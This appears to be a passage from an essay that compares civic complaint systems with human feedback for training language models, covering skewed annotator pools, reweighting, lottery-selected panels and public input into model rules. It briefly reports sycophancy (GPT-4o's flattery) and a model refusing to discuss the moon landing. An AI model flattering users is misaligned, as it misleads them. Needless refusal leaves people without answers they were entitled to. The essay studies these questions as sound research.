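Developers tell annotators what to value, whereas a city tells residents which kinds of request it accepts but not how much a pothole should bother them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto quotes the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The researchers had written the instructions and answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

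Instructions to annotators can outweigh the make-up of the pool. In the example of comments on poems, the skewed pool gave the blunt answer 66% of the labels, although only 42% of users wanted it. Suppose the instructions favour gentle comments, and annotators follow them half of the time and their own taste the other half. The blunt answer's share falls to 33%, and the model becomes gentle, as most users want. If the instructions favoured blunt comments instead, even a representative pool would give the blunt answer 71% of the labels.

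This weakens the lesson about the annotators but raises the question of who writes their instructions, usually a much smaller group. It is also hard to know how closely annotators follow those instructions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most methods sections in major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between annotators. Coyne adds that annotators told to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" are left unsure whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's.

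### Judging other people's questions

Boston residents mostly report problems a few metres from home, while annotators often judge answers to a stranger's question and are never affected by the result. Annotators have no motive like that of the people who complain most about aircraft noise, so the danger of a loud minority is smaller.

But people with a stake also know things that others don't. Someone who asks how to appeal a parking fine will find out whether the advice worked, while an annotator can only judge whether it sounds right.

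Having a stake can also distort judgment. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, because people are probably easier to flatter about their own ideas than about a stranger's. However, separation is impractical for long conversations, because someone has to choose an answer before the next message can be written.

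### Nobody can inspect a preference

Researchers could show under-reporting in Houston because they had measured the roads. Garg describes another approach, in which researchers used an AI model to find flooded streets in dashcam images without waiting for anyone to report them.

Some model answers allow a similar check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, distinguishes rewards that a program can calculate, such as whether code passes its tests, from rewards that a trained model has to estimate. It recommends making tasks checkable where possible, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

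Many requests have both kinds of requirement. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with g. A program can check the first letters, but not whether the poem is good.

For matters of taste, which leave nothing to inspect, the lesson from civic reporting still applies but is harder to act on.

### One repair, one shared model

When a repair crew goes to the north of a town, the south has to wait. Garg compares civic reporting with voting and with matching children to schools. School places are close to zero-sum, because a place given to one child is not available to another. An election produces one result for everybody. Civic reporting is in between, since a repair is local but everyone may benefit from the information.

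A shared model is most like an election, so unequal participation matters less than it does in pothole reporting. Because a badly chosen style of answer affects every user, differences in views matter more.

The comparison holds better for some parts of a model. A mistake a model makes only in Arabic harms only people who use it in Arabic, so a shortage of Arabic-speaking raters has much the same effect as a shortage of callers in one district.

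### A city cannot choose its residents

A city can advertise its 311 service, but it can't choose who lives on a street. It is also hard to get people to take part. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on local projects, Garg reports that turnout is sometimes 5% or less and estimates that it is below 2% in New York. Citizens' assemblies can be better balanced because the organisers choose among volunteers and can adjust each person's chance of selection. Garg points out that this is possible only because an assembly is meant to include a small part of the population.

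Developers choose who sits on a panel of annotators, so a skew that a city has to live with is partly a choice for them. A city that gets too few reports from a district has to persuade residents there to call, whereas a developer can hire different people, within limits. Employment law, for example, prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group. Developers who rely on thumbs-ups are in much the same position as the city, because users decide whether to give feedback.

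### Does payment remove self-selection?

Payment gives people a reason to take part even if they don't care about the answers, but they still choose whether to join. For example, the panel that Sana and colleagues drew by lottery contained only people who had already signed up to Prolific and agreed to join PRISM. A wage also appeals most to people with no better-paid work available, so the same $15 an hour will attract different people in Dhaka and in Boston.

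Crowdworkers may be unusually well educated even when the buyer doesn't require a degree. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled emotions and bias in Icelandic blog comments. About 65% had a university degree, and 36.5% had a master's, though men and women took part in nearly equal numbers. Fewer people completed the later tasks, and the researchers suspected fatigue or a preference for other tasks. They suggest showing tasks in random order, which would spread the labels more evenly but would not change who stays to the end. Some participants may have had reasons other than money to take part, so the study is better evidence about crowdwork in general than about payment.

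Some evidence about people who drop out is reassuring. *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) compared workers who left a study with those who stayed, and found no significant differences in gender, in whether they came from the global north or south, or in whether they preferred to do one task at a time or several. All the dropouts left before receiving any notifications from the tool being tested, most of them on the first day. But this is one study, and it could not include people who never signed up.

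The jobs people turn down may matter more. On open marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, workers choose from a list of tasks. According to a checklist in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), workers may avoid some tasks or abandon them early, which would skew the group that remains. The checklist presents this as a risk and does not measure it, but the same skew could plausibly affect preference data.

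Suppose 40 out of 100 workers find a certain kind of joke offensive. If half of those 40 skip a job judging such jokes and everyone else accepts it, only 20 of the 80 who take part object. The share of objectors has fallen from 40% to 25%, although everyone who took the job answered every question. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a judgment is missing depends on what it would have been. In this case, an annotator's silence does carry information, but the developer never sees who skipped the job.

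Some workers also supply far more labels than others, so payment weakens self-selection without removing it. *Design Choices* paid about £2.50 or £1.88 per batch, depending on the method, and paying by the batch lets fast workers earn and contribute more unless the buyer sets a limit. Figures for individual workers are scarce. The clearest case is still the small group who supplied most of Anthropic's early data, though the company had chosen to keep working with them.

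### Three roles for annotators

Whether an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a problem depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, in which case their decision counts because they represent the public.

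Nobody among the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey was 65 or older. Whether that is a fault, and of what kind, depends on their role:

| Role | Purpose of the labels | Problem with having nobody aged 65 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | To apply the designers' standards | None, if younger people can apply them |
| Evidence about facts | To find the right answer | The panel may miss errors or harms that older people would notice |
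| Evidence about a community's views | To estimate what people think | The estimate is wrong where older people think differently |
| Authority | To decide on the public's behalf | Older people have no say, even if the decision would be the same |

Coyne says that under extension, concerns about representation are "simply misplaced", and he would even expect a bias towards annotators who resemble AI designers. This view is consistent, but it leaves decisions to a few people, and a company that holds it can't also present its annotators as the voice of the public. Coyne warns that presenting them this way can appear to shift responsibility for harm away from the company while it keeps control.

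More judges usually help when the question is factual. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But their judgments are not independent if they all lack the same experience. If none of them uses a screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind people, all 101 may approve an answer whose layout makes no sense when read aloud. A few screen reader users could spot the fault, even if their share of the panel doesn't match their share of the population. A panel meant to estimate a community's views, by contrast, should roughly match the community's makeup, like the sample in an opinion poll.

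A panel with authority must meet stricter requirements. Coyne compares it to a "mini-legislature", whose members must be a random or representative sample and whose decisions the developer agrees to follow. It makes no sense to select members because they agree with the designers or with each other.

To build *DynaSent* (2020), a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, researchers removed Mechanical Turk workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, while acknowledging that some may have had "a genuinely different perspective". That threshold was lenient, since someone choosing at random among three or four labels would disagree with a clear majority 67 to 75% of the time. But when a sentence had more than five labels, the researchers kept the labels from the workers who agreed with the majority most often. Discarding the others may improve evidence about what a sentence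 means, but the equivalent in a legislature would be not counting the votes of members who are often in the minority.

A pothole report is evidence about a fact, and a request for a new tree is evidence about what someone wants. A vote on a city's budget is an exercise of authority. In none of these cases are residents applying the mayor's judgment to new cases on the mayor's behalf. The lesson from civic reporting therefore applies to annotators who supply evidence or hold authority, and hardly at all to those who apply a developer's views to new cases.

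Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. A question about the dose of a medicine calls for evidence about facts, and one about offensive language calls for evidence about the community's standards. Whether a model should take sides in a political controversy is a matter for authority. He would mostly leave tone to the developer, which has a right to decide how its product speaks. This seems too generous to developers, because GPT-4o's flattery was largely a matter of tone, and OpenAI itself worried about its effect on users' mental health.

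### How much of training still depends on human judgments?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 using a reward based on human comparisons. In 2024, Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* recalled a rule of thumb of 10,000 instructions and 100,000 preference labels, but described the work behind it as increasingly out of date. According to Lambert and Timbers' *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek centred its R1 model on large-scale training on checkable tasks in January 2025, and in 2026 several developers trained groups of specialist models and merged each group into one.

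DeepSeek has since gone further, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it no longer uses conventional reward models, which need many human labels and output a single score. Instead, the model itself grades answers using rubrics (lists of written criteria) and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The paper does not give the size of that set.

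Other developers also use AI judges where they once needed people. To train an open model, *Olmo 3* (2025) combined preference pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs built by a rule designed to give a clear difference in quality. AI models also judge matters of taste. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had models such as Gemini and Claude vote on which of two stories was better and kept only pairs with high agreement, though it also used some human judgments.

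Cost explains much of this. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 to more than $10, and an AI label at less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost between $100,000 and $1 million from people, but less than $1,000 from an AI. Experts can cost far more. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that one set of 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, or $100 each. That total was 167 times the cost of the computing power used in training.

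People still provide some of the feedback, however. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that training aims at the values in the company's written constitution, but that crowd workers still help with "preference selection". Neither card's description of training states how much of the feedback comes from people.

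NVIDIA's *RLBFF* (2025) calls human feedback and checkable rewards the two main kinds of reinforcement learning in this stage of training. It combines them by turning people's written comments into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether code is readable. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers depend heavily on RLHF. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account, although companies may differ in how much they rely on it.

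Human labels can still add something that AI judges miss. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for judging research reports, and tested how often the rubrics favoured the report that people preferred. In one setup, they did so 61.5% of the time after training with an AI judge, 64.8% after training on human preferences, and 65.7% after training on a combination of the two. The test measured agreement with people, so it favoured training on people's choices, but a developer who wants to please users needs to know how well the rubrics match people's preferences.

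Human judgments can also influence a model indirectly. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) notes that developers often train AI judges on the output of models such as GPT and Claude, which rely heavily on human annotation. The preferences of earlier annotators may therefore persist in a model even if its developer hired no annotators.

The human share has clearly fallen for mathematics and code, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much it has fallen for tone, helpfulness and taste. Replacing people with AI judges does not remove skew. A developer who uses one AI judge for 100,000 labels is in effect getting all the data from a single rater. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. The individual habits of 100 annotators partly cancel out, but a judge biased towards long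 answers can push all 100,000 labels in that direction. *Olmo 3* reports a length-related bias in its unfiltered preference pairs.

Rubrics also require someone to decide what matters. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest objects for a museum exhibition. Its "hard rules" require the answer to include exactly five objects and to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". A program can count the objects, but a person or an AI model has to judge whether the answer is intriguing.

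### Residents, annotators and users

On most of these points, people who react to answers inside a chat product resemble residents more than they resemble annotators:

| | Residents who report | Paid annotators | Users who react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of skew | Motivation, trust and awareness | Entry rules, wages, vendors and choice of jobs | Use of the product, mood and habits |
| What silence may mean | No problem, or no report | The person never took the job | Dislike, indifference or not noticing the button |
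| Whose standards apply | Their own | Partly the developer's | Their own |
| Stake in the answer or repair | Usually high | Usually low | Often high, but they react within moments |
| Independent check | Inspection | Only if the answer is checkable | Only if the answer is checkable |
| Who lives with the result | Mostly people nearby | All users | All users |
| Can the institution choose who takes part? | No | Largely | No |

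## How can the missing voices be estimated or brought in?

The cheapest correction is reweighting, which counts some contributions more and others less so that the mix of groups matches a target population. It requires no new labels, only a record of which group each label came from and each group's share of the population.

### Weights of one third and two

In the example of comments on poems, group A supplies 60% of the labels but makes up 20% of users. Dividing each group's share of users by its share of labels gives a weight of 1/3 for A's labels and 2 for B's. Out of 100 labels, A's 60 count as 20 and B's 40 count as 80. Support for the blunt answer falls from 66% to 42%, the true figure for all users, and a model trained on the weighted labels becomes gentle.

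The estimate also becomes less precise, because fewer than half of the labels now carry most of the weight. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$. For the 100 labels on poems, the formula gives 60, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 60 labels collected in the right proportions.

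The effective sample size falls quickly as an underrepresented group supplies fewer labels. If group B had supplied only two of the 100 labels, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about three. If B had supplied none, weighting could not correct for its absence.

### When weighting makes the answer worse

Now suppose that the members of group B who react prefer the blunt answer 30% of the time, but the many who never react would prefer it 60% of the time. The weighted figure stays near 42%, because the labels have not changed. If hardly anyone in B reacts, and A's silent members think like its active ones, true support for the blunt answer is about 66% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6).

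By coincidence, the unweighted labels also gave 66%, so the developer has replaced a correct figure with a wrong one. The model then gives the blunt answer 4% of the time instead of 99.9%, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the labels.

Reweighting works only if, within each group, the people who respond resemble those who don't. In symbols, the condition is

$$P(R \mid Y, c) = P(R \mid c)$$

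where $R$ stands for whether a person responds, $Y$ for what they prefer and $c$ for their group. For people in the same group, knowing someone's preference must not help to predict whether they respond.

Finer groups can make this assumption more plausible. If B's silent members are mostly old and its active members mostly young, weighting by age as well will bring the estimate closer to the truth. But if people of every age click mainly when an answer delights or annoys them, the data will still be missing not at random, however finely the developer divides the groups. Like the adjustment of pothole complaints in Kansas City, the correction is reliable only to the extent that its assumption holds.

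### Estimating who clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), of Cisco, try to relax this condition in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They want to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are good when few users click thumbs up or down and dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones.

The method automatically sorts chats into topics by the wording of their prompts. For each topic, it estimates the share of good answers, $q$, the chance that a satisfied user reacts, $r_+$, and the chance that a dissatisfied user reacts, $r_-$. Out of $n$ answers on a topic, the expected counts are $n q r_+$ thumbs-up and $n(1-q) r_-$ thumbs-down. The method then averages the estimates across topics, weighting each topic by its share of all chats, so that topics with many clicks do not count for more than their share.

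With two counts and three unknowns, each topic has many solutions. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, with 40 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down:

| Share of good answers | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 8% | 8% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 40 | 40 |

Duplicate reports solved a similar problem for fallen trees, but here the solution has to come from a prior, an assumption about likely values made before seeing the data. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to react. Both figures can vary by topic, and neither is directly about the quality of the answers. In the example, the first assumption on its own implies that 57% of the answers are good (40 divided by 7% of 1,000) and the second implies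 71%, so the method estimates a compromise between them.

To test it, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored model answers from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and counted a score of at least 7 as good, which made 62.5% of them good. Then they hid the scores and simulated the clicks. Each topic got its own response rate and its own ratio between dissatisfied and satisfied users, up to a limit. The table shows how far three estimates were from the truth, in percentage points:

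| Dissatisfied users react at most | Plain average of clicks | Standard weighting by topic | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as satisfied users | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives the smallest error of the plain average as 25 points, but its table and text give 2.5.)

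When dissatisfied users click more often, the method's errors are 4 to 13 points, much smaller than the alternatives'. When they don't, the method corrects for a bias that isn't there and does worse than a plain average. It also gives a range to show its uncertainty. With a limit of ten, it put the share of good answers between 38% and 72%, and in 50 repeated simulations such a range always contained the true share.

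The central estimates are less impressive than they look. Guessing 50% every time, without using the data, would have been 12.5 points off in each row, about as far off as the method's two worst results. The simulation also suited the prior, because it drew satisfied users' response rates from a range whose midpoint was exactly 7%.

A developer with a real product has to find its own values. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down from a dashboard and assuming, for this step only, that half of all answers are good. But for a product with a single topic, both assumptions then lead back to an estimate of 50%. They reply that their prior is loose enough to allow for a wrong guess. That is a fair defence of the estimate's wide range, but not of its central figure.

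For the question of whose feedback shapes a model, the larger limitation is that the method groups answers by topic rather than by user. It can adjust for users who complain more about code than about recipes, but it can't detect whether older people or Arabic speakers are missing from the feedback on both. It also dropped 49% of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic, and unusual requests may well come from unusual users.

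The test also included no clicks from real users. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of chats that people have judged, which would also show whether the prior is right. Since a developer would have to recruit people to judge these chats, it could also consider whom to recruit.

### A lottery for raters

Researchers can choose a sample that reflects the target population from the start. Sana and colleagues, whose panel of 145 people produced the highest-ranked model in their tests, used LEXIMIN, an algorithm that organisers also use to select citizens' assemblies. Given a pool of volunteers and a list of quotas, it considers every panel that would meet the quotas. It then designs a lottery among those panels that makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

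Suppose a pool has eight graduates and two non-graduates, and a panel of four needs two of each. Both non-graduates are certain to be chosen. The fairest lottery gives each graduate a 25% chance, whereas a careless organiser might always pick the same two graduates.

These chances can also serve as weights. In the version that kept everyone's labels, Sana and colleagues minimised

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_i p_i L_i$$

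where $k$ is the size of the panel, $p_i$ is person $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i$ is the average loss on that person's comparisons. In the small example, each non-graduate counts four times as much as each graduate, so the two groups have equal influence, just as they would on the panel. The researchers prove that this weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw.

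The quotas required each group's share of the panel to be within 10% of its share of American adults, so a group that makes up half of adults needed between 45% and 55% of the seats. The pool had 1,394 people, but no panel larger than 145 could meet all the quotas. The quotas also covered one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and graduates even if none of the women were graduates.

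The lottery panel's model did much better than the weighted version against the model trained on everyone's labels. The second-best model was trained on labels from 230 members of an American sample that PRISM's organisers had already put together, and the panel's model beat it 57.6% of the time. Americans had written the principles used in the test, but having more Americans cannot explain the panel's lead, because most of its members took part from other countries.

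But the lottery may not explain it either. Sana and colleagues gave each person equal influence in both of their own versions, no matter how many comparisons that person had made. They describe no such adjustment for the other two. Some of the benefit they attribute to representativeness could therefore come from limiting the influence of busy raters, which a developer can do without knowing anyone's age or religion.

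### Asking people who would not have clicked

Choosing among volunteers leaves out everyone who never volunteers. A developer could reach more of them by choosing users at random and asking each one a short question, such as which of two answers they prefer.

Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users which answer they prefer and 600 reply, 42% of them choosing the blunt one. Support for the blunt answer among all 1,000 must be between 25%, if the other 400 would all choose the gentle answer, and 65%, if they would all choose the blunt one. That range is too wide to show which answer most users prefer, but it is much narrower than the range from hearts, which is almost 0 to 100% when one message in a thousand gets a heart. The developer also knows which 400 people didn't reply, and can try some of them again with an easier question.

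The random choice should be among users, not among conversations, or the heaviest users would get the question more often than everyone else.

Limits on heavy users address a narrower problem. If one person leaves 400 hearts and another leaves one, a developer can count each person once, as Sana and colleagues did with their raters, or count at most ten hearts from each. Either rule reduces a few enthusiasts' influence on the model but doesn't bring in anyone new. A limit can also remove useful information, as may have happened when researchers cut back the reports of FixMyStreet's busiest users in deprived areas.

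People who don't use the product never see its questions, so reaching them takes a survey or quotas like those Zhang and colleagues used in five countries. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race (Anthropic, 2026).

The results show that asking only keen users would be misleading. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in private. They were more often young, male, urban and college-educated than other Americans, and they worried less about every harm on the list. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% feared that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all.

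However, 74% of the keenest users wanted the government involved in regulation, close to the 71% of the public who did. A skew in who answers can therefore matter for one question and not for another, even when the same people answer both. The survey was online, so it could not reach people without internet access. Anthropic reports no change to its models as a result of the survey.

Another route is to reuse existing surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset of preferences from the nationally representative Integrated Values Survey. This brings in people who have never rated a chatbot's answer and perhaps never would. But a person's views on religion or family do not determine how they would like a chatbot to comfort a grieving friend, so somebody has to infer that preference for them.

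### Principles from a thousand Americans

Sana and colleagues used principles from an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in their test. In that experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people wrote rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's rules instead of comparing answers.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because the survey company didn't track it. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with anyone, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was practical, but it removed the people least likely to appear in any other source of feedback. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

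Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people can agree with a statement, disagree or pass. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. To choose the rules, the researchers multiplied the share who agreed with a statement in one group by the share who agreed in the other, and kept statements that scored at least 0.723.

Suppose 99% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. With groups of 708 and 386 people, the sizes shown in the paper, about 82% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.495, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

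*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly answers this, because it lets the smaller of two large groups block a rule. But it does little for a small minority that the algorithm doesn't identify as its own group. If 5% of people in each group strongly object to a rule and everyone else agrees, the rule scores 0.90 and passes easily.

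Anthropic then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's rules and one on the company's own constitution, its written list of principles. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more of them described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The two models were almost equally good at language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, where the improvement was comparatively large. On a separate rating of harm, the company's model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, which means that it would win about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's text calls this harmlessness and its table calls it harmfulness, so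 it is not entirely clear which model did better.)

When the researchers compared the models' opinions with those of Americans, the public's model was two to three percentage points further than the company's from every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as its rules on impartiality would suggest. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the company's model refused to answer.

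So people may want a chatbot that does not share their views. A developer who reweighted labels until the model's opinions matched an opinion poll would have missed this. But the experiment changed only part of the training, since both models still learned helpfulness from the same human feedback. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules.

Anthropic's more recent *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution of its model Claude. One conversation led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests. The participants were invited experts, though, and ordinary members of their traditions may see things differently.

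### What OpenAI did with people's rankings

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of several sensitive prompts, then tried to work out what rules they had in mind. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

The company tested whether these people agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the document, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

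The 80% agreement may be inflated. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement could therefore be between participants and earlier raters, regardless of what the document contains.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, which staff reviewed. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the document. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. OpenAI changed the document but published no before-and-after test of a model, so outsiders can't tell how much the public's views affected ChatGPT's answers.

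A follow-up shows how a minority view can disappear even after people have expressed it. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good answers. They had prepared some of these, and the same participants had written the others. They also made a short version with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One person wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their pool.

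They tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When one answer met the criteria better than another, a typical participant preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predicted the group's average ranking better than individual preferences, as one would expect if people's tastes differ and averaging hides the differences.

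### Defend, recruit, reform or replace

Cities have faced the same choice between correcting the data and changing the process. Garg lists four options for an institution whose participants are unrepresentative, and each has a counterpart for developers:

| Option | In a city | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system | Show that it still works better than any realistic alternative | Show that the skew doesn't change which answers win |
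| Recruit more widely | Advertise to groups that rarely take part | Ask random users, or hire raters by quota |
| Reform the system | Send inspectors where few people report | Keep the feedback, but test the model for people who don't give any |
| Replace it | Plant trees by need instead of by request | Train on written rules instead of clicks |

Garg expects different systems to need different options, often several at once. Recruitment advertisements only help if people respond to them, and he also suggests removing practical obstacles, for example by providing childcare at citizens' assemblies. Reweighting can conflict with other principles. Giving some people's ballots more weight in a binding vote would violate "one person, one vote", but it may be acceptable when the result only advises officials. Preference labels look more like advice, since developers already decide how much each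 kind of feedback counts.

He himself prefers reform, with a "sufficient" quality of service for those who don't take part. For street trees, that could mean officials decide how many each neighbourhood gets, according to need, and residents' requests influence only the exact spots.

At the New York Public Library, readers can have a book sent to their local branch from any other. Using the library's data, Garg and his colleagues found that people in richer neighbourhoods used this service more, which moved books out of branches in poorer ones. They designed a rule for choosing which branch sends each book, so that readers still get what they request but branches where people make few requests don't lose too many of their books.

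### A default for people who never click

A language model's equivalent of those shelves is its default behavior, which is how it answers someone who has changed no settings and given no feedback. Skilled users can ask for blunter comments or a simpler explanation. People who don't know they can ask are stuck with the default, and they are probably less likely to leave a thumbs-down.

Giving them adequate service would require a different question from the one on a preference label. Instead of asking which answer people like best, a developer could ask which answers they find acceptable, and choose a default that does reasonably well in every group. Suppose the users who send in poems gave these replies:

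| Answer | Acceptable to group A | Acceptable to group B | Acceptable to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 95% | 40% | 51% |
| Gentle | 30% | 95% | 82% |
| Honest but kind | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The gentle answer pleases the most people overall, but it fails 70% of group A. The third answer lowers the overall share of people pleased by four percentage points and leaves no group badly served. The developer can still use hearts and thumbs to learn what each person likes once they have shown a preference. Garg accepts this kind of trade-off, provided that institutions choose it openly.

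Developers can check some minimum standards without waiting for users' opinions or complaints. For example, they can test whether medical advice is as accurate in Arabic as in English, or whether a screen reader can handle the layout of an answer. This is like a city sending inspectors to streets where nobody reports problems.

Questions of taste may need more than one default. OpenAI mentions this as possible future work, with each default reflecting a different set of values. But then the model must predict which one suits a new user, or the user must choose, and people who never change the settings may still get a default that doesn't reflect their values.

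### What it costs to know who is missing

Matching raters to a population requires personal information about them. Sana and colleagues needed seven facts about each person, including religion, marital status and employment. Even without names, such records can identify people. If each of the seven facts had four categories, there would be 16,384 combinations for a pool of 1,394 people, so many people would have a combination that no one else in the pool shared.

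The researchers used anonymous codes and set no quota for people who preferred not to answer. That respects their choice, but the panel may have too few or too many of them. The problem would be worse inside a chat product. Many people already avoid chatbots because they worry about their personal information, and a form asking for their religion is unlikely to change their minds. A developer who wants to limit the risk could ask a small panel for these details instead of ordinary users.

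Someone also has to decide which population the raters should match. Sana and colleagues chose American adults. Other developers might choose their current users, all potential users, or everyone the model's answers affect.

The choice of target population can change the outcome. In the original example, group A makes up 20% of users, and 42% of all users prefer the blunt comments. If the developer instead aims at people who write poems every week, and half of them belong to group A, support rises to 60% and the model becomes blunt. The labels are the same in both cases, and each result is representative of its own target population.

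Garg thinks the public and policymakers are best placed to make such choices. In the projects by Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies and their partners decided whom to ask and what to do with the replies. The public may not be content with that. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government (20%) or independent experts (43%). An outside body could set the target population, or a developer could publish its results for several target populations, so that people can see which of its decisions depend on the choice of target.
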